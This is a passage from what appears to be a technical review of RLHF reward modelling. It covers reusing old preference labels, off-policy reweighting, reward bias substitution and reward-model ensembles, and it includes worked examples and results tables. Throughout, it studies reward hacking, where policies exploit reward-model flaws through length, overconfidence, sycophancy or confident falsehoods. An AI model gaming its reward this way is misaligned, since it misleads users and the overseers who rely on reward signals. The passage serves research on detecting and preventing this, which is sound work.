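Most early systems used the newest reward model, trained on pooled data, as Bai and colleagues did. They called this "online" training, but noted that they trained a new model each time instead of continuing with the old one. The choice of reward model mattered less for Ouyang and colleagues, whose labels were mainly for outputs from supervised policies.

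*Llama 2* reports that Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons of its own, drawn from its latest chat models as they improved. Meta trained the final helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness labels, plus samples of its safety labels and of open-source comparisons. About 70% of the open-source comparisons came from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website, so they should have been less relevant to the current policy than labels from earlier rounds. Touvron and colleagues still saw no harm from including them, and kept them in the hope that they would help prevent reward hacking. This is indirect evidence that old labels do not make a new reward model worse.

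Meta also considered quality, not just age, when choosing its reward model. When it sampled several answers to a prompt and fine-tuned the policy on the best one, it scored the answers with the best reward model available at the time. It held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch as test data, so forgetting in a new reward model would show up as lower accuracy on earlier batches. Holding out test data this way is a simple safeguard for anyone who plans to discard older reward models.

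None of these projects compared the newest reward model with a combination of old and new ones, so their choices show what was practical rather than what was best. The projects also date from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence of how developers train current models. Dong and colleagues noted in 2024 that outsiders lacked full access to the data, models and training details behind the iterated RLHF of Claude and Llama 2.

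### Reweighting old labels towards the current policy

Pooling gives an old label as much influence as a new one, and latest-only training gives it none. The reweighting that Ackermann and colleagues use in place of new labels, called off-policy corrected reward modelling, lies in between. If π₁ wrote responses A and B and πᵢ is the current policy, the label on that pair gets the weight

w(x, A, B) = [πᵢ(A | x) × πᵢ(B | x)] / [π₁(A | x) × π₁(B | x)].

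A person's probability of preferring A to B is the same whichever policy wrote the responses, so it cancels out of the ratio, w. The reward model then minimises the average of w times the usual loss. A pair counts nine times as much if both responses have become three times as probable, and a quarter as much if both have become half as probable. With unlimited labels, this gives the reward model with the lowest expected loss on the current policy's responses.

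With limited labels, the weights quickly become too large, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token of a 200-token answer becomes 10% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 190 million times more probable. A few pairs would then dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so they shrink the weights by raising the probability ratio to the power 0.001, which alone reduces a weight of 190 million to 1.02. They also compare the current policy with a mixture of 90% of the old policy and 10% of the current one.

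Ackermann and colleagues trained the policy in stages of 100,000 samples. After each stage, they retrained the reward model with new weights and made the current policy the reference for the KL penalty. They then used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to measure how often the policy's answers beat reference answers.

| Task and policy | Standard RLHF | Three corrected stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
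| Summarisation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average over several seeds (three). The gains on summarisation are large, and they persisted when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the verdicts, with a rise from 57.0% to 70.4%.

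It is much less clear that the reweighting produced the gains. In a separate single-seed test, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving only the KL reference, while keeping the original reward model, won 67.5% and so gave about two-thirds of the improvement. The rest could come from the weights, or from switching to a newly trained reward model that doesn't share all the old one's exploits. The second explanation is quite plausible because the weights are so close to 1. Another test also supports it: Ackermann and colleagues varied the power from 0.001 to 0.03, and win rates moved between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend. A run with a retrained but unweighted reward model would separate the two explanations.

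Reweighting also cannot add information that the old labels lack. If no labelled pair differs in an exploit, the gradient on that exploit is zero whatever the weights. Using the method across rounds would also require the probability of each old response under the policy that wrote it. A developer could record these probabilities when collecting the data, but Ackermann and colleagues tested only labels from a single starting policy.

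### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A correction that works as intended can still create a new exploit. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model. To make the model less wordy, they subtracted λ × (number of tokens)/100 from the reward, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four seeds at each setting.

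Between the lowest and highest settings, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the training had succeeded. In the runs without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

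Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another and with quality, so a policy that can no longer increase its reward through one of them does so through another. For example, a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models treat unhedged answers as confident. Some of the lost accuracy may instead come directly from having less room to answer, but the length figures still wouldn't show that loss.

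Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved, even if the true reward of every response is known. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), so the result of optimisation depends on the reference policy π_ref. The proof keeps the test set and the original and corrected reward models fixed and changes only the reference policy. Depending on that policy, the same correction succeeds, shifts the bias or overcorrects. They also surveyed 30 published works on removing biases, and none reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved.

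A length penalty is cruder than a round of new labels, because labellers who see both wordiness and overconfidence can mark down both at once. But they label the last policy's outputs, and overconfidence may only become common once wordiness is no longer rewarded. Labellers can't then correct it until the next round, and that correction may encourage another flaw. Lamparth and colleagues expect that in iterative refinement generally, each unchecked round will pass a relocated bias on to the next.

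The new exploit may also be harder to spot than the one it replaces. Labellers can easily see that an answer is too long, but they have to check the facts to recognise a confident falsehood. Those who don't check would miss the exploit or even reward it, and pooling the data would keep their mistaken labels in the training set. Older reward models offer little protection, because they were trained on responses written before the exploit became common.

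The better safeguard is to optimise a policy briefly against the new reward model before the full run and compare its outputs with those of a policy optimised against the old one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness, and repeating the test from at least two reference policies of different lineages. Checkpoints from earlier rounds are convenient, but they all descend from the same supervised model, so at least one policy should come from elsewhere.

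## Combining scores: the mean, the minimum and the penalty for disagreement

A developer who keeps several reward models can compare their scores to look for errors. If one model scores a response 4 points too high and two others score it accurately, the gap suggests an error that the first score alone would not reveal. The formulas for combining scores are the same whether the models come from one round or several, though almost all the experiments use models from a single round.

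### Three objectives and one example

Let r₁, ..., rₖ be the scores that k reward models give to one response, and let m be their average. The policy's reward, before the KL penalty, is then

- mean objective: R = m
- minimum objective: R = the lowest of r₁, ..., rₖ
- disagreement penalty: R = m − λ × [(r₁ − m)² + ... + (rₖ − m)²] / k

The expression after λ is the variance between the models' scores, and λ sets its weight. In this invented example, λ is 0.5 and three models score an honest response and a response that exploits a flaw in model 1.

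| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Exploit | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 | −1.12 |

The mean objective ranks the exploit above the honest response because model 1's large error outweighs two correct low scores. The minimum objective and the disagreement penalty both rank the honest response higher. For this reason, Coste and colleagues call these two objectives conservative, but not the mean.

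The penalised score of −1.12 is lower than the score from any of the three models. If model i's score rises slightly, the penalised reward changes by

[1 − 2λ(rᵢ − m)] / k

per point, which is negative once rᵢ is more than 1/(2λ) above the average. With λ = 0.5 the threshold is 1 point. Model 1's score for the exploit is 3.7 points above the average, so raising it further would lower the reward. That is useful when model 1 is wrong, but it also punishes a real improvement that only one model scores correctly. The minimum objective can ignore such an improvement but never punishes it.

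Penalising the variance also makes λ hard to reuse with another ensemble. If every score doubles, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so the same λ penalises disagreement twice as heavily relative to the mean. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, as Eisenstein and colleagues do, avoids this. With a multiple of 0.5, the honest response scores 1.92 and the exploit 0.99.

### The argument for caution

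The case for the conservative objectives has three premises:

1. Optimisation finds exploits where a reward model overestimates the true reward.
2. For each of those responses, some other member of the ensemble does not overestimate it.
3. That member's low score removes the incentive to produce the response.

If the second premise holds for every response, the lowest score is never above the true reward. A policy whose responses average 1.5 under the minimum objective therefore has a true average of at least 1.5. A single reward model can't guarantee this. Coste and colleagues conclude that optimisation will not lead to overoptimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward.

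Optimising the lowest score in an ensemble can reduce the true reward even when that score never overestimates it. Suppose one response has a true reward of 3 and a lowest score of 1, and another has a true reward of 1.5 and a lowest score of 1.4. A policy that switches from the first response to the second raises its score from 1 to 1.4 but halves its true reward. A lower bound on the true reward rules out the worst outcomes, but it prevents a decline only if it is below the true reward by about the same amount for all the competing responses.

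The second premise can also fail outright, because members trained on the same labels can share an error that no way of combining their scores would reveal. The third premise holds only if all the members' scores have the same zero point, which training does not guarantee.

### Offsets and normalisation

The free constant in Bradley-Terry scores can undo the benefit of a conservative objective. Suppose that model 1, the one with the flaw, happens to score everything on this prompt 10 points lower:

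| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −8.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −1.33 | −8.0 | −12.46 |
| Exploit | −4.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.03 | −4.0 | −3.23 |

Model 1 now gives the lowest score to both responses, so the exploit ranks higher under the minimum objective. It also ranks higher under the disagreement penalty, because the offset has moved the models' scores further apart on the honest response. The developer has added two reward models that score both responses correctly, but the exploit still ranks higher under all three objectives.

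The usual remedy is to normalise each model's scores before combining them:

normalised rᵢ = (rᵢ − average of model i's scores) / (standard deviation of model i's scores),

with the average and standard deviation taken over a common set of responses. Suppose all three models averaged 1.0 on ordinary responses before the offset, so that model 1 now averages −9.0. Subtracting each model's own average gives 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2 for the honest response and 5.0, −0.5 and −0.6 for the exploit. The minimum objective prefers the honest response again, by 0.8 to −0.6.

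The practice of normalising and averaging reward models' scores goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who trained simulated robots and Atari agents on people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. By default, they used three reward predictors, normalised each one separately and averaged the results. They also normalised the agent's reward, noting that comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the scores. Ibarz and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward, which is a reason to fix the spread of a reward model's scores as well.

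Christiano and colleagues used disagreement between the predictors to choose which clips to label, not to penalise the agent. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the predictors differed most. They describe this as a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked less well than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement among three predictors may therefore be a poor guide to where new information is needed, and we should also be less confident that it shows where the reward is wrong.

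Normalisation works less well for language models than for games, because subtracting one overall average does not remove constants that differ between prompts. If the algorithm samples several responses to each prompt, as GRPO does, the developer can remove these constants exactly by subtracting each reward model's average score for those responses before taking the minimum.

Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the noise in the scores of a model that has learned little. Because score differences are log odds, such a model should give scores that lie close together, and normalisation stretches them until they are as spread out as those of a well-trained model. This matters for models from successive rounds, which may have learned from very different amounts of data. For these models, subtracting the average without rescaling is safer, provided they have the same architecture and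 training settings.

### What caution can cost

A low score may be a mistake. Suppose a third response is better than the honest one, with a true reward of 3.0, and the three models score it 3.2, 3.4 and 1.5. Its mean is 2.7 and its penalised score is 2.34, so it ranks above the honest response under both objectives. Under the minimum objective it ranks below the honest response, with 1.5 against 1.8, because model 3 scored it too low.

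The minimum of several reward models' scores systematically underestimates the true reward. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the lowest of three scores is on average 0.85s below the true reward, and the lowest of five is 1.16s below it. This shortfall is harmful only because it is larger for unfamiliar responses, on which reward models are less accurate. Optimising the minimum therefore discourages good new responses along with exploits, and adding models makes this worse. Adding models to an average reduces its error, which has standard deviation s/√k for k models, from 0.58s with three models to 0.45s with five.

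The best objective therefore depends on the kind of error. The mean suits cases where every model makes many small, independent errors. The conservative objectives are better when one model makes a large error that the others don't, which is the kind of error that optimisation exploits. Only experiments can show which kind dominates in practice.

### A test with five reward models

Coste and colleagues ran the most thorough early test of the three objectives. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They trained proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 46,000 prompts, with and without the 25% label noise.

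Coste and colleagues trained all five members of each ensemble on the full dataset, because less data leads to less accurate models. The members also had the same settings, and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and in the order of the data. Christiano and colleagues had instead given each predictor a random resample of the comparisons, which leaves out about 37% of them on average. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains each of five preference models on a separate partition of the data. Reward models from successive rounds would be closest to this last design if each learned only from its own round's labels, although their data would also come from different policies.

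In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter models, all three objectives raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result of optimising each member alone. The mean objective achieved gains of this size too, so the figures support using several models but are little evidence for taking the minimum or penalising disagreement. Those two objectives showed an advantage only in the shape of the curves with noisy labels, where the mean objective was the only one to overoptimise.

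With PPO, the conservative objectives reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it, with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. With an ensemble and the small KL penalty, the policy also stayed near its best gold reward in a run of 10,000 PPO steps, more than three times the usual length.

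Coste and colleagues measured the variance between ensemble members' scores during PPO. Under the mean objective, the variance almost tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times under the mean objective, but only about 20% under a disagreement penalty with λ = 0.1. The mean objective had evidently led the policy to responses on which the members disagreed, as the argument for caution would lead us to expect. The small increase under the penalty is weaker evidence, because the penalty rewarded the policy for keeping the variance low.

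Another result supports ensembles in general. Training against one member led to less overoptimisation than training against the others, even though that member had the highest validation loss. A developer therefore couldn't have used validation loss to pick the safest member and discard the rest.

Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth usually helped little. Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. The gains also persisted with larger reward models, more training data and 35% label noise.

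Coste and colleagues also printed a few sample answers, which are less encouraging. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated that it was a major hub until it reached the length limit. The policies trained on the conservative objectives didn't repeat themselves, but one placed the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Small reward models probably can't tell a correct distance from a wrong one. If so, none of the five would have given the wrong answers a lower score.

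These results all come from a single round, in which the labels were collected once and the reward models never changed. Coste and colleagues explicitly leave open whether ensembles help as much when developers retrain the reward models on fresh labels. A new round already corrects some of the errors that an ensemble protects against, so the gain from using one could well be smaller. The minimum objective has another problem across rounds, because the models may differ in age and quality as well as in their random errors.

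### How much of the gain comes from caution?

A percentage gain in gold reward depends on where the gold model's zero lies, so it is hard to interpret. Coste and colleagues also report how often a response from the ensemble-trained policy had a higher gold reward than one from a policy trained on a single member. A rate of 50% means no improvement. These are the results with 25% label noise:

| Optimisation | Size of reward models | Mean objective | Disagreement penalty |
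|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7M | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44M | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3B | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7M | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3B | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The headline gain of 75% corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons (second row). In best-of-n sampling, averaging accounts for most of the benefit, and the penalty adds between 0.4 and 3.6 points. Under PPO, the penalty adds 7 to 8 points, and with the smallest models the mean objective is barely better than a single reward model. The penalty probably matters more under PPO because PPO can keep moving towards responses that one ensemble member scores too highly, while best-of-n can only choose among responses the starting policy already produces.

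Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* that ensembles consistently beat a single reward model, but that subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean did only about as well as using the mean alone. They used 7-billion-parameter models, three-member ensembles and GPT-4 as the judge. Their best-of-n tests stopped at 200 samples, or 4.3 nats of KL divergence by the usual formula, against 8.4 nats for Coste and colleagues. Conservative objectives should matter most under heavy optimisation, so the two results are compatible, and a developer who optimises lightly may need only the mean.

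### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of separate reward models multiplies the cost of training, memory and scoring. Most of a reward model is a transformer that turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small final layer, or head, turns the embedding into a score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared three ways to build an ensemble of k members, where M is the number of parameters in the transformer, L the number in a head and A the number in an adapter:

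- Separate models need k(M + L) parameters.
- A shared transformer with k heads needs M + kL.
- A shared transformer with k heads and k adapters needs M + kL + kA.

The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights. With a 7-billion-parameter transformer, an ensemble of three separate models has about 21 billion parameters. Three heads on a shared transformer add about 12,000 parameters to the original 7 billion. If each adapter has 20 million parameters, a LoRA ensemble of three has about 7.06 billion.

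Putting several reward heads on one shared transformer takes the least compute, but it removes most of the variety between ensemble members. The heads receive the same embeddings, so if the transformer represents an exploit in the same way as a good answer, every head will give the exploit a high score. Heads trained on the same labels also tend towards similar weights, so their disagreement may be small even when all of them are wrong. LoRA members can represent a response differently, but each adapter requires its own pass through the transformer, so LoRA saves memory but not scoring time.

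Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that LoRA adapters alone did not turn a language model into a good reward model. They first trained the whole transformer with several heads on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters on another. In best-of-n sampling, the LoRA ensemble matched the ensemble of separate models and did better than the ensemble of heads on a shared transformer. With PPO, the policy trained on the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, against 4.20 for the shared-transformer ensemble. The reported errors are 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference could be chance.

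### Uncertainty from one model's last layer

It is also possible to estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure how unfamiliar a response's embedding is. If e is the embedding, written as a column of numbers, the uncertainty of its score is

U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = cI + the sum of eᵢeᵢᵀ over all responses in the training data.

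Here b scales the result, c is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. M measures how much training data lies in each direction of the embedding space. Suppose embeddings have only two entries, b is 1, and M has 1,000 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with embedding (1, 0), which resembles much of the training data, has an uncertainty of 0.03, while one with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 0.32. The inverse of M can be computed once in advance, so calculating the uncertainty adds very little computation when scoring a response.

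The formula follows from a theorem about infinitely wide networks, so for real reward models it is a heuristic. M also counts the chosen and rejected responses separately, although a label is informative only about features that differ between them. If both responses in every training pair contained an invented citation, invented citations would count as familiar and U would be low, even though the reward model had learned nothing about them. Building M from the difference between the two embeddings in each pair would fix this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a Bayesian estimate that does so, but the paper's own method does not use it.

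Zhang, Ton and colleagues consider penalties on individual responses too pessimistic, so they don't subtract U from each response's reward. Suppose a policy gives answers A and B equally often. One plausible reward function scores them 3 and 1, and another scores them 1 and 3. Both functions give the policy an average of 2. Taking the lower score for each answer gives an average of 1, because it combines the second function's score for A with the first function's score for B.

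Their method, AdvPO, instead looks for the single set of final-layer weights that is worst for the policy as a whole, within the range the data allows. The policy then maximises its advantage over a set of acceptable reference answers under those weights. Subtracting the reference answers' scores also cancels any constant added to the reward.

### Robustness of the sign of an update

Ono and colleagues, by contrast, argue against pessimism because a worst case shared by all responses produces one correction in a single direction, which can't distinguish responses with reliable scores from those with unreliable ones. Their method, SignCert-PO, makes a separate adjustment for each response.

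They start from a variant of GRPO that samples eight responses to each prompt. A response's advantage A is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes the response more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative, so an error that changes the sign of A pushes the policy in the wrong direction. To measure how close a response is to such an error, Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the reward model's final-layer weights that would flip the sign:

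Δ = |A| / (distance between the response's embedding and the group's average embedding).

This is because the advantage equals the final-layer weights multiplied by the difference between those two embeddings, so a given change in the weights moves the advantage of an unusual response further. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, which shrinks it, or reverses its sign if Δ is less than ε. The method sets the threshold ε for each batch so that a fixed share of the advantages, between 10% and 50% in the tests, changes sign.

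Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 2, at distances of 1 and 8 from the group's average embedding, and ε is 0.5. Their values of Δ are 2 and 0.25, and their adjusted advantages are 1.5 and −2, so training reinforces the first response and suppresses the second. The same rule would turn an advantage of −2 at distance 8 into +2, so the policy would learn to produce an unusual response that the reward model scored below average. A disagreement penalty can only lower a reward, so it would never do this. Reinforcing such a response is the least intuitive part of SignCert-PO, and it means that the method is not simply a more cautious objective.

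Ono and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on AlpacaFarm, the instruction-following dataset that Coste and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of the final policy's answers that the gold model rated above reference answers.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
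|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Single reward model | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Disagreement penalty, three models | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Behaviour-supported regularisation | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

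SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six columns and beats AdvPO in all six, by 1.2 to 13 points. It needs only one reward model and adds almost nothing to the time per training step, whereas AdvPO took about 45% longer with Pythia 1B. However, Ono and colleagues wrote their own implementation of AdvPO, which makes the comparison less decisive. They also chose every method's settings by gold win rate, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

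In the Pythia 1B summarisation test, SignCert-PO's final gold reward was higher than the peak reached with the single reward model at the same KL coefficient. That peak came at a KL divergence of about 100, so stopping there would not have closed the gap. SignCert-PO did not replace the KL penalty, since gold reward collapsed with or without the method when the coefficient was 0.001. SignCert-PO's advantage was largest when the reward model had learned from 116,000 pairs, the smallest dataset tested, and shrank as the data grew.

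The disagreement penalty did badly. On summaries it was worse than a single reward model in all four columns, and with Pythia 1B it was worse than no reinforcement learning. On AlpacaFarm it beat the single reward model, but its win rates were within 1 point of the untrained policy's. There the penalty seems to have prevented harm without producing improvement, which is the drawback that critics of conservative objectives predict.

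Ono and colleagues used a different setup from Coste and colleagues, so their result is not a failed replication. They used three members instead of five and penalised the standard deviation instead of the variance. To keep the total size comparable, they also made each member smaller than the single reward model they compared the ensemble with, for example 410 million parameters against 1 billion. Their result suggests that a developer with a fixed amount of memory may do better with one large reward model than with three small ones. The members' size can't fully explain the result, because larger members did not improve it with Pythia 1B. The penalty's best results in both papers come from AlpacaFarm, so it may suit some tasks much better than others.

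### Bayesian reward models

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds uncertainty into the reward model itself. The model describes each response by a list of non-negative factors, and the reward is the sum of these factors, each multiplied by a non-negative weight. During training, the factors and weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, and a prior pushes most of them towards zero. A factor keeps a substantial weight only if it helps to explain many labels, which should remove features that happen to accompany good answers in a small part of the data.

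With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the Bayesian model matched 74.2% of held-out preferences, an ensemble of ordinary reward models 69.9% and a single one 68.8%. On RewardBench, which uses different kinds of data, the Bayesian model scored 72.5%, the ensemble 65.2% and the single model 64.5%. The ensemble was about 1 point more accurate than the single model in both tests, a much smaller effect than Coste and colleagues found on gold reward after optimisation. The Bayesian model also relied less on length. On pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

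A reward model's performance under optimisation matters more than its accuracy on fixed pairs. Duan and colleagues report that best-of-n sampling overoptimised an ordinary reward model, while the Bayesian one continued to track the gold reward. They also used the Bayesian model to train two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO. Each policy improved on five of eight standard benchmarks and got worse on the other three.

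In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of answers, two human experts preferred the trained Llama policy 51% of the time and the original model 31% of the time, with ties in the rest. One expert favoured the trained policy by 52% to 42%, the other by 50% to 20%. The test compared the policy only with the model before PPO, so it shows that training against the Bayesian reward model helped, but an ordinary reward model or an ensemble might have produced the same improvement.

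## Independent and shared errors: when combining reward models helps

Averaging reward models' scores helps because errors in different directions partly cancel, as they do when averaging repeated measurements of a length. Errors that all the models make in the same direction don't cancel, and a policy can exploit them as easily as it could exploit a single model's errors. An ensemble therefore helps more when its members' errors have less in common.

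### A proof that averaging works

Monteiro Paes and colleagues provide the strongest theoretical result in favour of the mean objective. They compare two ideal policies with the same KL penalty, one that maximises the gold reward and one that maximises the mean of k reward models' scores. As k grows, the second policy's gold reward approaches the first's, and the expected gap is at most proportional to 1/√k.

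The proof has two steps. The first shows that

gap ≤ C × (standard deviation of the gold reward) × (root-mean-square error of the score),

where the standard deviation and the error are averages over the starting policy's responses, and C depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. The second step is that averaging k independent errors with mean zero divides their root-mean-square size by √k. Using four models instead of one therefore halves the bound.

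The effect on a single exploit can be much larger, because the ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/β). Suppose β is 0.1 and one model overrates a response by 0.5. Optimising that model alone makes the response e⁵, or about 148, times more probable than it should be relative to the others. Averaging it with three models that score the response correctly reduces the error to 0.125 and the factor to about 3.5. The same exponential can make C very large when the penalty is weak, so the theorem shows how the bound improves with more models but can't be used to predict how well an ensemble of five will do.

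The theorem has three premises:

- The reward models are independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs.
- The gold reward and all the models' scores are bounded.
- For every response, the average score over all possible draws equals the gold reward.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Repeated training runs have different random seeds, but they usually learn from the same labels. If labellers overrate confident prose by 1 point, every run will tend to learn that mistake along with some random error of its own. The mean of many runs then converges to the gold reward plus 1 point for confident prose, and the policy converges to the best policy for that mistaken reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave this kind of systematic bias to future work. They also used a single reward model per task in their experiments, so they did not test the theorem on ensembles.

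### What correlation costs

Partly shared errors cancel only in part. Suppose that each of k reward models has an error with mean zero and variance σ², and that the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. Then

variance of the mean error = σ² × [1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k].

With five models and independent errors, the variance is 0.2σ². With ρ = 0.5 it is 0.6σ², which is what 1.7 independent models would give. In general, the effective size of the ensemble is

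k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

At ρ = 0.5, an ensemble of any size is equivalent to at most two independent models. Going from five models to ten doubles the compute needed for scoring and raises the effective size by about 0.15.

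Studies of language models used as judges suggest that their errors are correlated enough to limit the benefit of combining them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families was worth about 2.2 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39. Adding judges beyond the fifth barely helped, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

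*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result, with ten judges worth 3.5 independent ones. In a comparison closer to a typical reward model ensemble, two judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. By the formula above, five judges would be worth about 2.0 independent ones if they differed only in seed and 2.6 if they were different models. These figures are only a rough guide to reward models, because the judges give verdicts instead of scores and the seed result comes from one pair.

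### An error that every member shares

The conservative objectives rely on at least one member giving a bad response a low score. In this invented example, all three members overrate a flawed response by about 2 points, and the disagreement penalty has a coefficient of 0.5.

| Response | Gold reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
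| Honest | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Flawed | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

All three objectives score the flawed response about 1 point higher. The variance between the models' scores is also lower for the flawed response (0.007) than for the honest one (0.027), so a developer who treated disagreement as a warning would be more suspicious of the honest response.

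Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the members' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share, so a cleverer way of combining the scores can't solve this. Each score is the sum of the response's true quality and the model's error. If we add some amount to the quality and subtract it from every model's error, the scores stay the same. The scores of 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9 fit a response worth 1.0 that every model overrates by about 2 points, and they fit equally well a response worth 3.0 that every model scores almost perfectly. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble, such as a human label or a verified answer, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

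Disagreement is also a poor guide to how reliable the mean is. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with variance S and an independent part with variance U. The mean's error then has variance S + U/k, while the expected variance between the models' scores is U(k − 1)/k, which doesn't depend on S at all. Compare two ensembles of five:

| Ensemble | S | U | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
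|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| Independent errors | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The models in the second ensemble disagree ten times as much, yet the error of their mean has about one-fifth the variance. High disagreement does show that at least some models are wrong, but models that agree may all share the same error.

### How search enlarges the loss

The variance of the mean describes its error on a typical response, but best-of-n sampling tends to select responses with large positive errors, and these are more likely to appear as n grows. Afrin and Shihab bound how much harm this can do.

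Let z₁, ..., zₙ be the mean score's errors on n sampled responses, and let v be their variance. Suppose also that the errors have mean zero and that large ones are no more common than under a normal distribution. For any positive t, the expected value of exp(t × the largest error) is at most n × exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

expected largest error ≤ (log n)/t + tv/2.

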